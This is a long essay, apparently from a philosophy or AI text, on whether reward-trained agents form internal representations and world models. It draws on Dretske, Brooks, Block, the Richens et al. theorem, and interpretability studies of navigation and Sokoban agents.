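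Values behave like beliefs when they turn out to be wrong. If I want coffee and have none, I try to get some, but if I believe there is coffee in the pot and find the pot empty, I change my belief. When an artificial rat expects a return of 0.9 and gets nothing, the learning rule lowers the value. The value therefore functions as an estimate of a fact, roughly that *from here, if I carry on as I usually do, I will collect about 0.9*.

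The same number also leads the rat towards the lever, as a desire would. Rusanen and colleagues mention Ruth Millikan's distinction between *indicative* representations, which represent how things are, and *imperative* ones, such as motor commands, which represent how things will or should be. A value seems to be both, but either aspect can exist without the other. Hennig and colleagues' networks learned to predict drops of liquid and had no actions to choose, so their values were only estimates. An agent that learns tendencies to act without estimating values has only the imperative aspect. Its tendency to press the lever may be unwise, but it isn't false. A value therefore becomes a goal only because the rest of the agent uses it to choose actions.

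Even when a value is an estimate, it depends partly on the agent. Rusanen and colleagues point out that sugar is usually rewarding for a capuchin monkey but not for a cat. If the monkey gives sugar a high value and the cat gives it a low one, neither is wrong about sugar.

Values also contain very little information about the agent's surroundings. If a lit lever and an open door both have a value of 0.9, the agent can't tell them apart by their values. A reward-trained agent with only values would represent how well it was likely to do, but not what was in front of it. To find representations of lights, walls or food, we have to look at the internal states the agent uses to calculate its values.

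### A copy that nobody rewarded

Dretske's account makes representation depend on an agent's past. The standard test of this idea is Swampman, an imaginary creature created by chance as an exact double of a living person. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the critics' argument. Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so theories that base content on evolution or learning imply that his states are about nothing, although he seems to think and talk just like the original. Ludwig makes a similar point about a person who has existed for exactly five minutes. We would still explain what he does by his reasons, without asking how he had learned anything.

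Artificial agents are often copied exactly. An engineer can train the rat's network, save its weights to a file and load them into a second robot that has never received a reward. The two robots respond to all lights and glints in the same way. If a state can represent the light only when reward has acted on that particular network, the original has representations that the copy lacks. This is hard to believe, particularly since an engineer may save and reload the "original" many times during training.

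Dretske's supporters need not accept this result. The copy's light unit causes pressing because the original's did, and the original's did because it indicated the light when food depended on the light. Past reward therefore still explains the copy's wiring, much as an engineer's design explains the wiring of a thermostat she has never touched.

This answer fails for a network whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match the trained ones. Nobody will ever come across such a network, since a million 16-bit weights have 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings, but the case is still a useful test. No reward explains the network's wiring, even indirectly, so its light unit represents nothing on a history-based account. On an account like Ramsey's, however, any map the network contains is a representation as soon as the robot uses it to find its way.

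Each view has a problem. The random robot has no history that gave its light unit the function of responding only to lights, so it is hard to say what makes its response to a glint an error. Ramsey can appeal to the robot's task to explain error in maps. A map is about whichever maze the robot is trying to get through, and it is wrong wherever it doesn't match that maze. This works well for maps but not for a single light unit, which Ramsey doesn't count as a representation anyway. But if history is essential, two robots can be identical in every part and in everything they do, yet only one of them represents anything.

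The choice affects what researchers would have to find in a reward-trained agent. If the right history is enough for representation, they only have to show that reward recruited an indicator. If representation requires an internal model, reward is only one way to build one, and researchers have to look inside the network to check whether it is there.

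## World models: whether competent action requires one

If researchers could prove that competent behavior requires an internal model, they could infer one from an agent's behavior without looking inside it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued nearly the opposite in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), which described a series of mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Each part of a robot produced one kind of activity and connected directly to the world through its own sensing and acting, without passing representations to the other parts.

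Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. For example, a robot might have one part that turns it away from anything close by and another that drives it forwards whenever the way is clear. It can cross an office without a floor plan, even if somebody has moved the chairs, because it senses the chairs wherever they are.

This works for facts that the robot can sense when it needs them, but no sensor can detect what would happen if the robot did something it hasn't done. A rat can't see how often pressing an unreliable lever would deliver a pellet. Brooks could answer that the rat doesn't need to predict this if it has the right habits. The dispute is then about how much an agent can do with habits before they amount to a model.

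A theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 shows that, under strong assumptions, the best controller of a system always responds to the same state in the same way. People take it to mean that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it establishes much less. A controller that took the same action in every state would also respond consistently, but nobody would call it a model.

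### A theorem about general agents

Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proved a stronger result. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. If it takes action a in state s, it arrives in state s′ with a fixed probability P, called a *transition probability*. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities with bounded errors. Someone with accurate estimates could simulate the environment under any course of action.

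The agent receives a goal along with its observations, and its choices involve no randomness. The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either on the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these. For example, a robot that must clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger has a goal of *depth* 3. A goal can also allow alternatives, such as cleaning the two rooms in either order.

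The agent's probability of achieving a goal may fall short of the best possible agent's by at most a fraction δ (delta), called its *failure rate*. If the best possible agent would succeed with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed with probability at least 0.72. This limit applies to every goal up to some maximum depth n.

For any n greater than 1, the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

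|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Take a lever that works half of the time, so P = 0.5, and an agent with δ = 0.1. If the agent can handle goals up to depth 51, the limit is

√[2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (50 × 0.9)] = √(0.5/45) ≈ 0.11

At depth 2 the limit on the error is about 0.75, which is useless, since guessing 0.5 for every probability would never be wrong by more than 0.5. At depth 501 the limit is about 0.03. Depth can even make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but at depth 501 the limit is still as low as 0.1.

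For rare events, the limit on error can be larger than the probability being estimated. If a lever delivers a pellet on only 1 press in 100, the limit at depth 51 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.02, twice the probability. The agent could therefore be as competent as the theorem requires without having learned that the lever ever works. It also doesn't have to learn all the causal relations in its environment. If a light and a buzzer always come on together, the transition probabilities may be the same whether the light sets off the buzzer or the buzzer sets off the light.

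### How an agent's choices reveal probabilities

The proof amounts to offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a lever delivers a pellet with probability 0.7, and a researcher who doesn't know this wants to infer it from the artificial rat's choices. She gives the rat the goal of pressing the lever ten times and getting either at most r pellets or more than r. The rat must first turn left to go for the low number or right to go for the high number, so she only needs to see that turn to know which it chose.

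The rat should turn right when r is 0, because it will almost certainly get more than 0 pellets, and left when r is 10, because it can't get more than 10. The probability of getting at most 6 pellets is 0.35, and the probability of getting at most 7 is 0.62. A rat that always chooses the more likely option therefore turns right for every r up to 6, and left from 7 onwards. The researcher can work out from this switch that P lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More presses would narrow the range.

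A less reliable rat may switch in slightly the wrong place. If it turns right when r is 7, it succeeds with probability 0.38 instead of 0.62, which is a failure rate of 38%. That is too high for a rat with δ = 0.1 but allowed for one with δ = 0.4. Even the second rat has to turn right when r is 6 and left when r is 8, because the wrong turn would reduce its chance of success by 46% and 82% respectively.

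The researcher can repeat this for every state, action and outcome to recover the whole model without examining the network's internals. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model, and Richens and colleagues derive the model from a policy and its goals.

Their second theorem concerns agents that are good only at goals they must achieve on the next step. Even if such an agent is perfect, its policy places no limits on any transition probability. Suppose the rat has two levers, wants a pellet from its next press, and chooses the left one. This is the right choice whether the levers work with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. The rat only needs to know which lever is better, and a connection of Thorndike's sort between situation and response is enough for that.

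Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method on agents trained on recordings of random movement through a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the method can extract a model from an imperfect agent, but it doesn't show that an agent that learned from reward would have one.

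### Agents that toss coins or work in the dark

Many real agents choose partly at random, and few can see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both kinds of agent, under some conditions.

For agents that choose at random, the failure rate must be below ½, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between two options would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The limit on the error is also looser. For a lever with P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 501, it is about 0.05, compared with 0.03 before.

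The result for agents with limited sight is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same. If the rat makes its bets about the lever in total darkness, it only has to get the first turn right. After that, it can move and press at random, and it will eventually press the lever ten times. As Cifuentes explains, the rat loses nothing by being slow, and it can achieve the goal without ever detecting that it has done so.

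Both features matter. If the goals concerned what the rat observes, and everything looked the same to it, the rat could do as well as possible without knowing anything about the lever. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent also had to be quick. We therefore learn little from the extension about an agent like the rat in the T-maze, which has to remember a light to find its food.

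Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. In the original proof, the goal of getting exactly five pellets from ten presses contains 252 alternatives, one for each order in which that can happen. Cifuentes needs only two alternatives at a time, a run of successes or a run of failures. Suppose a perfect rat would rather bet on three presses in a row without a pellet than on one press producing a pellet, but would rather bet on the single pellet than on four presses in a row without one. Then P must be less than (1 − P)³ and more than (1 − P)⁴, so it is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

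These bets are close to being questions about probabilities, so it is not very surprising that an agent that answers many such questions correctly has information about the probabilities. The theorem makes this precise and shows how much information the agent must have. But its conclusion is closer to its assumptions than the phrase "general agents contain world models" suggests. Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of tasks would also be sufficient. If they are right, and some of those tasks look less like bets, the result would be more impressive.

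### Whether reward produces the competence

Neither theorem involves reward. Both assume an agent that is already competent, and they hold whether it became competent through reward, imitation or programming.

An agent trained on one reward may not have this competence. The artificial rat can collect every pellet in its maze if it has learned the right turn at each junction. But it has no way of receiving another goal, such as visiting the third junction twice and then returning to the start, so nobody can get it to make the choices from which a model could be recovered. Likewise, the noughts-and-crosses program learned to win and has no way of receiving a different goal, such as filling the corners first.

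An engineer could change this by showing the rat a goal at the start of each trial and rewarding it for achieving that goal. Reward would still be the only training signal. If the rat became good enough at deep goals, its policy would have to contain an accurate model of the maze. This would cast doubt on premise 3 of the argument about reward, at least for anyone who counts such a model as inner representational activity.

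But the rat might never become good enough, because a rat that begins by acting at random will hardly ever complete a chain of fifty sub-goals and get a reward to learn from. The theorem therefore supports Silver and colleagues' claim that some kinds of success require knowledge of the environment, but not their conjecture that a good learner would acquire it.

Richens and colleagues apply their result to animals too. An animal that had to succeed at such tasks on the first attempt, perhaps because failure meant death, would have needed a world model. They suggest that this could explain mental abilities that others attribute to social life or uncertain food supplies. If so, the result explains why a model would have been useful, but not how animals came to have one.

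They also conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents", and that this removes a key reason for leaving models out of an agent's design. The first conclusion is true in the sense that an agent with the required competence must contain the information in a model. But if training on reward can supply this information, an engineer may still prefer to leave it to training, particularly since models of the real world are hard to build.

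### Block's look-up table

The theorem holds regardless of how the agent works internally. Suppose the artificial rat has an enormous table instead of a network, with a row giving the best action for every combination of goal and history. A researcher could offer this rat the same bets and recover the same probabilities, even though the rat only looks up actions and never calculates a probability.

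In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a machine of this kind against behaviourism. Critics following Chisholm and Geach had argued that someone may behave as if in pain because of an overwhelming desire to seem to be in pain. Block begins by noting that this objection does not carry over easily to intelligence, because it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. A behaviourist could therefore give up on translating "belief" and "pain" into behavioural terms and still hold that anything with the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever people say to it is intelligent.

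Block's counterexample is a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the conversation so far and types the next line. The machine would always respond sensibly, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence at all. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He doesn't require this processing to resemble ours. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, and then discovered that their minds worked quite differently, it would be chauvinism to decide that they weren't intelligent.

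The rat's table doesn't need a programmer, because reward could fill in its rows one at a time, as it did for the noughts-and-crosses program. One might object that the machine only passes on the intelligence of its programmers, who had to decide which conversations were sensible, but that objection wouldn't apply to a table filled in by reward. The contents of the rows would then depend on how the lever really works, but the rat still wouldn't calculate any odds.

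A policy can imply information that nothing in the agent uses. A tide table for a harbour contains information about the motion of the moon, and an astronomer could extract some of it, but a sailor can follow the table without thinking about the moon. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They prove that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else, although they cite research that reports signs of planning inside a trained agent. The title of the conference version of their paper, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), could easily suggest that they prove the agent uses the model.

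Brooks need not reject the theorem either. He denied that a robot's parts have to pass representations to one another. The information could be spread over thousands of separate habits, and an observer could assemble it into a model even if the robot never did.

### What counts as a world model

Some researchers define "world model" to exclude look-up tables. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) consider a program that predicts positions in noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves so far. They think it is unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game.

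On their definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a weighted sum, can recover a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activity. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network takes in camera images and sends commands to the motors. If such a function can recover the cleaner's position on a floor plan from the network's internal activity, the network may have a model of the room.

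Li and colleagues add further conditions because a probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons. The model is *learned* only if an equally simple function could not have recovered it directly from the camera images, and *emergent* only if none could recover it from the motor commands. It is *causal* if it helps determine what the network does. They illustrate the causal condition with a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers held that unit at 0 and positive ones when they held it at 1.

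For Richens and colleagues, a world model consists entirely of information about the effects of actions, which Li and colleagues deliberately leave out of their definition. A system can therefore meet either definition without meeting the other. The rat's giant table has a world model only on Richens and colleagues' definition. A vacuum cleaner that tracked its position would have one only on Li and colleagues' definition if nobody could work out from the machine where a turn of its wheels would take it.

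The methods that go with these definitions have different weaknesses. Richens and colleagues warn that a trained probe may compute part of the model itself, so it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent or in the probe. Their own method avoids this problem because it uses only the agent's choices, but it may miss a good model in an agent that plans badly with it.

Others use the term even more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together, and notes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model. Zhu's definition covers any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. With a definition this broad, agreeing that reward-trained agents have world models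 would settle very little.

To have a representation, an agent must also be able to get things wrong. The main theorem doesn't show this, because it recovers the model from a competent agent, and that competence makes the model accurate. Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent only has to choose well by the standards of its own model. The same method then recovers that model, including its mistakes. Suppose someone repairs the lever overnight so that it always works, and the next day the rat still bets as if P were 0.7. The researcher would recover the old value, 0.7, from the rat's choices. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't prove that the agent has one.

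### Finite memory and new cases

Block's look-up table only has to be possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one possible counterexample refutes such a claim. But whether training produces inner models is a question about agents that could actually exist, and none of them could contain such a table. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has up to 20¹¹ × 5¹⁰, or about 2 × 10²¹, possible ten-step histories. The table would need a row for each history, and a new set of rows for each goal. The environment has only 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. An agent with limited memory would use far less space by storing estimates of these probabilities and calculating its choices from them.

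A table filled in by reward would also not help with new goals, just as a separate response to each sequence of ten lights did not help with an eleventh light. Every bet about the lever depends on the same number, P, so a rat that stored an estimate of P could handle bets it had never faced. Unlike the rat with the table, it would then be using the information itself.

This makes it likely that a very capable agent of limited size uses something like a model, but doesn't prove it. Training may not find the most compact solution. A network might instead learn many rules of thumb, each covering one family of bets. One rule might be to go for the high number in short bets when r is below 6, and another to avoid betting on long runs of failures. With enough of these rules, the rat could choose fairly well in new cases without a single estimate of P anywhere in its network.

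After the lever was repaired, a rat with a single estimate could correct all its bets by changing one number, while a rat with separate rules would have to relearn them family by family. Actual networks may fall in between. Li and colleagues mention a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, without reward. Researchers found a model of the board inside it, but also found that it relied on various brittle rules to make its predictions.

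## Maps and plans found inside reward-trained agents

The Othello network learned from recorded moves, so its board model is not evidence of what reward can produce. Researchers have also looked inside agents that learned from reward, and searched for a map of a house in one study and a plan to solve a puzzle in another.

### Finding the way without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to walk through simulated copies of real houses without sight, hearing or touch. The agent gets a target such as "5 metres north and 2 metres west". At each step it receives its position and heading relative to where it started, its last action, and a signal that indicates when the target is close. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It has 2,000 steps to stop within 20 centimetres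 of the target.

Its network has three recurrent layers of 512 units each, of a standard type called LSTM (long short-term memory). No part of the network is laid out like a floor plan, and nobody trained it to predict its surroundings or draw a map. The only training signal was reward. For each move the agent received

r = d − d′ − 0.001

where d is the length in metres of the shortest walkable route to the target before the move, and d′ is its length afterwards. Stopping at the target earned 2.5.

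Suppose the target is 3 metres away behind a wall, and the route around the wall is 9 metres long. A step forward along the route earns 0.25 − 0.001 = 0.249. A step back along it earns −0.251, even if that step brings the agent closer to the target in a straight line. The simulator can calculate these rewards only because it has the floor plan, so the reward contained information about walls that the agent couldn't sense. But Wijmans and colleagues tested the agent in 18 houses it had never entered, where it received no reward, so anything it stored about their layout had to come from its own movements.

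After about 2 billion steps of training in 483 simulated scenes, the agent reached 95.1% of its targets in the new houses, some of them 30 metres away. It scored 62.9% for efficiency, where 100% means always taking the shortest route. Wijmans and colleagues compared it with a simple insect-inspired program that heads straight for the target and follows any wall it hits. Even when they gave this program the direction to turn at each wall, it scored only 46% for efficiency.

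### What the blind agent remembers

Wijmans and colleagues tested how much of its past the agent used by repeatedly rebuilding its memory from only its most recent observations. The agent almost never succeeded with only one observation, even though that observation included its position and the target. Its performance improved as the memory covered more steps, up to about 1,000, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average.

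The figure of 1,000 is imprecise, because the agent had never learned to work with a shortened memory. Agents trained with a fixed memory limit did better than this test suggested. But even with a limit of 256 steps, the longest that Wijmans and colleagues could feasibly train, these agents did not match the original.

The agent's memory includes information about collisions. It has no touch sensor, but if it tries to move forward and its position hardly changes, it has probably hit something. A probe of the network's activity detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. Accuracy was 96% using just 10 of the 3,072 numbers that make up the memory.

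Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory at the end of a trip, covering the area within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each drawing by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two covered together. The average score was 32.5%, which means that about half of each overlaps if the drawing and the true plan are equal in area. Drawings from an untrained agent's memory scored 12.5%, so training had made the memory much more useful for drawing a map.

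But the decoder is itself a substantial network, and it had learned what houses are usually like. If the agent had walked beside one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, making a corridor. The agent may have remembered only where it went and what it bumped into, with the decoder filling in the rest. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the drawings depend on these regularities as well as on the agent's memory.

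To better test whether an agent could use this information, the researchers copied its memory, once it had reached its target, into a second agent. This agent had the same design and had been trained to start with such memories. It then made the same trip with an efficiency of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. Some of this improvement had other causes, since the second agent never had to attempt the 5% of trips on which the first agent failed. When the second agent started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network led along the same path, it scored about 13 points lower than with the trained agent's memory, so the contents of the memory account for about 13 of the 22 points.

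The memory was equally useful to newcomers making the return trip, for which a list of turns would be little help. Newcomers also left out the first agent's detours. When the first agent had taken an inefficient route, the newcomer's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on that route, or 0.55 metres on the return trip. Wijmans and colleagues take this as evidence that the memory supports inferences about places the first agent never visited. However, these distances are only one or two forward steps, so cutting corners might explain much of the effect.

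The agent's memory seems to contain spatial information that can guide it, but it is less clear whether any particular pattern in the memory represents a particular wall. Copying a whole memory shows that its contents matter, but not what each part does. A more precise test would be to edit the memory to include a wall that doesn't exist and see whether the agent walks round it. Wijmans and colleagues did not try this, but researchers have since done something similar with plans.

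### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. Its reward was −0.01 for each step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for completing the puzzle. After 250 million training steps, it solved 97.3% of puzzles it had never seen.

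The agent is model-free. Its network has three recurrent layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network runs through these layers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues call each run a *tick*.

They expected a planning agent to keep track of two things about each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto the square later in the game, and if so, from which direction it will next do so.
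- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off the square later, and if so, which way the next one will go.

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Drawn as arrows on the board, the directions trace the routes that the agent and the boxes will take. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict a square's values from the 32 numbers the network stores for that square. They scored each probe from 0 to 1, and a probe scored high only if it found most of the true arrows and drew few false ones.

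For the four push directions, probes on the middle layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93. Probes given the same square of the raw board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. This baseline is very weak, because a single square doesn't show where the nearest target is. But when both were also given the eight surrounding squares, the raw-board probes still scored about 0.4, while the network probes scored at least 0.93. The network had combined information from across the board and stored the result at the square where the push would happen.

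The method can also give a negative result. Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent plans a sequence of actions, such as "left, left, up". They trained larger probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's actions one to ten steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The agent's plan seems to represent what will happen at each square, not an ordered list of moves.

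### What happens when the agent has to wait

If the arrows are part of a plan, they should improve when the agent has more time to work it out. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 more ticks. Over these ticks, the arrows predicted more accurately how the agent and the boxes would later move.

Bush and colleagues also designed puzzles in which the obvious first move is a mistake. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the nearer box onto its target immediately earns a reward of 1 but blocks the corridor, which makes the puzzle impossible to solve. When corridors were 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of these puzzles without waiting. To reach that rate, it needed to wait two steps when corridors were 10 squares long and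 three steps when they were 14.

In the longest corridors, the probes showed a planned path growing backwards from the far end during the wait. When the path reached the entrance, the agent's plan changed to pushing the nearer box out of the way.

This is hard to explain as a learned response to the board. After three steps of waiting, the board and the agent's reward history are the same, but the agent's next move is different. A behaviourist could count the waiting time as part of the stimulus, but would still have to explain why a longer corridor requires a longer wait. The growing path explains this, because it takes more steps to extend along a longer corridor.

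Even so, the probes alone can't show that the agent uses the arrows, which might be a by-product of some other process that produces its behavior.

### Redirecting the agent

Bush and colleagues therefore tried to change the plan. They designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. A trained probe has a direction in the space of 32 numbers for each of its five answers. Adding that direction to the numbers at a square makes the network represent that answer more strongly there. They added the direction for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the direction for an arrow to the square where the long route began. They counted the change as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route.

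They did this for the agent's own path and for the path of a box, using 200 puzzles for each. They made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 original puzzles. As a control, they added directions from probes with random weights, scaled to about the same size.

| Change | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
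| Box's path, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent. Their results also varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's path in every layer. The first-layer result for boxes is therefore the least convincing, at 56.2% for the trained probes against 31.5% for the random ones. In the third layer, the trained probes clearly did better for both kinds of path. After a successful change, the decoded plan usually followed the long route even in squares that Bush and colleagues had not altered.

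Interventions also showed that the most readable information isn't always the most influential. In a nine-layer network from the same family, probes read the boxes' routes slightly better from the eighth layer than from the sixth, but changing the sixth layer redirected the boxes much more often. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers contain the box plan but only the sixth revises it.

Interventions also have limits. When the researchers added a direction too strongly, the success rate fell, probably because this pushed the network into a state that never occurs in normal play. A moderate change that redirects the agent as predicted is good evidence that the network uses the arrows to choose its moves, but it doesn't explain how the network produces them.

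### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban agent, trained on 10-by-10 boards. The agent's three layers together store 96 numbers for each square, one in each of 96 *channels*. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and concluded that 59 of them hold planned paths. For example, a high number in a "right" channel for boxes means that a box on that square will go right.

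They then erased what these 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, while still letting the network recalculate them from the current board. The proportion of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

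The plan begins as short segments next to boxes and targets. Some of the network's weights then extend a segment by one square in the same direction, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Weaker weights allow it to turn, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few squares, so another path can grow. When two paths conflict, the one with higher numbers suppresses the other.

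The weights that extend a path encode how each push changes a box's position, and the negative numbers keep the network from planning pushes through walls. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned model of how the game works. Based on this finding, they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4 so that longer paths would stay intact, which enabled the agent to solve a 40-by-40 board. They also found weights of this kind in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

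A path channel resembles one of Thorndike's connections between situation and response, since it links "box on this square" to "push right". But Thorndike's cats needed many trials to form a connection, while the Sokoban agent can form dozens of links on a new board before it pushes anything, and remove those that lead into a wall. Past reward shaped the process that forms the links, but it could not have strengthened the links themselves, because the agent had never seen that board.

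The arrows meet the conditions for representation fairly well. They correlate with later pushes, the network uses them to choose its moves, and they concern events that haven't happened yet. They can also be wrong. In one of Bush and colleagues' puzzles, the agent's first plan would have pushed a box into a corridor and shut the agent out, but the network replaced the plan over the next few ticks. The set of arrows can also fairly be called a small internal model in Ramsey's sense, because the network extends and corrects routes on its own grid before anything moves on the board. This is strong evidence against premise 3 of the argument about reward, the claim that a system shaped only through its behaviour cannot acquire inner representational activity.

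### What came from reward and what from the design

The Sokoban agent gets a lot of help from its architecture. Each layer has one position for each square of the board, connections run mainly between neighbouring squares, and the same weights apply everywhere. The network therefore doesn't have to learn that the board is a grid, or that what works in one corner will work in another. It also gets several rounds of computation before each move, which it can use to extend a path.

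But training, not the designers, made a channel stand for pushing right and made paths grow from both ends and retreat from walls. The network saw no solutions during training, and the only thing it was trained to predict was its own future reward. Training also included small penalties for large weights and for settling on one action too firmly, but these contain no information about boxes. Bush and colleagues examined the agent at intervals during the first 50 million steps and found that it began to benefit from waiting at about the same time as the arrows became readable.

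They also looked for plans in an agent with no recurrent connections, whose network passes each board through 24 blocks of layers. Probes and interventions suggested that it plans too, by refining its arrows from one block to the next. The arrows therefore don't depend on memory or several ticks per move. But this network also has a place for each square, so the result doesn't show whether an agent could learn to plan without a grid. Bush and colleagues say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

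The blind agent had no such grid, and Wijmans and colleagues deliberately avoided anything that would favour a map. They did give it an exact position at every step, a memory, and a reward calculated from the floor plan. The agent learned which parts of its experience to keep and how to use them in an unfamiliar house. Memories from untrained networks with the same structure helped a new agent no more than an empty memory did. The blind agent is therefore better evidence that reward can produce spatial memory without a spatial design, while the Sokoban agent is better evidence that a reward-trained network uses particular representations.

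AlphaZero is less useful as evidence because a built-in search helped choose its moves from the beginning. Bush and colleagues cite earlier work that found human chess concepts in its network, but these can't be credited to reward alone.

### When training produces no clear map

The blind agent learned to navigate new houses because it had trained in hundreds of them. Wijmans and colleagues also trained the same kind of network, with the same reward, in a single house with a fixed coordinate system. That agent memorized the shortest routes and reached every target in the house, but it reached none in a new one. Its training had not required it to work out an unfamiliar layout.

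The evidence for a map was less clear when the agent could see. Wijmans and colleagues tried to decode floor plans from the memory of an agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. On the overlap measure they had used before, the plans scored 40.1%, slightly worse than the 42.9% for an untrained network. On another measure, which gives equal weight to free and blocked areas, they scored 61.8%, compared with 53.1% for the untrained network. An agent that can see a wall has less need to remember it, as Brooks would have expected. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that maps appear only when there is no easier solution, but add that the sighted agent might keep a sparser map that their decoder couldn't recover.

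Training in a harder environment doesn't guarantee that an agent will form a map, either. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained model-free agents to survive in arenas of up to 96 by 96 squares. The agents could see only a 9-by-11 area at a time. Their reward at each step depended on how many of their health, food, water and energy levels were above half. They explored each new arena in widening loops, then returned directly to places where they had found food. Agents without a recurrent memory did much worse.

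Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this behaviour "planning-like" and used decoders to look for past and future positions in the network's activity. Decoding provides weaker evidence than an intervention, because an agent that usually keeps walking in the same direction has a fairly predictable position a few steps later, whether or not it planned to go there.

Some of their agents had a second training signal, which corrected the network's estimate of its own position rather than rewarding behaviour. Agents without this signal did just as well in small arenas but worse in large ones, apparently because they couldn't keep track of where they were. Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents didn't have this problem because they received their exact position at every step.

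## Reward as a teaching signal: how much structure it can produce

Simmons-Edler and colleagues' agents did better in large arenas when a second training signal corrected their estimates of where they were. Many researchers would expect this, because they think reward contains too little information to produce much internal structure in an agent. If they are right, premise 3 of the argument about reward could be false in principle but nearly true of any agent that engineers can train in practice.

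### The argument from scarcity

Information theory measures in *bits* how much we learn from an outcome. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p and finds out only whether it succeeded. The average number of bits it gets from each attempt is

p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

This is never more than one, which it reaches when p = 0.5. For an agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, it comes to

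0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08

The rare success is worth 6.64 bits, but the agent spends nearly all its time finding out that it has failed again.

The artificial rat could instead run a maze of 14 T-shaped units, with a reward of 1 only if it reaches the end without a wrong turn. The maze has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible routes, so picking out the right one takes 14 bits of information. A rat that turns at random gets less than 0.001 bits per run from the reward, on average. Somebody who showed it the route would give it all 14 bits at once.

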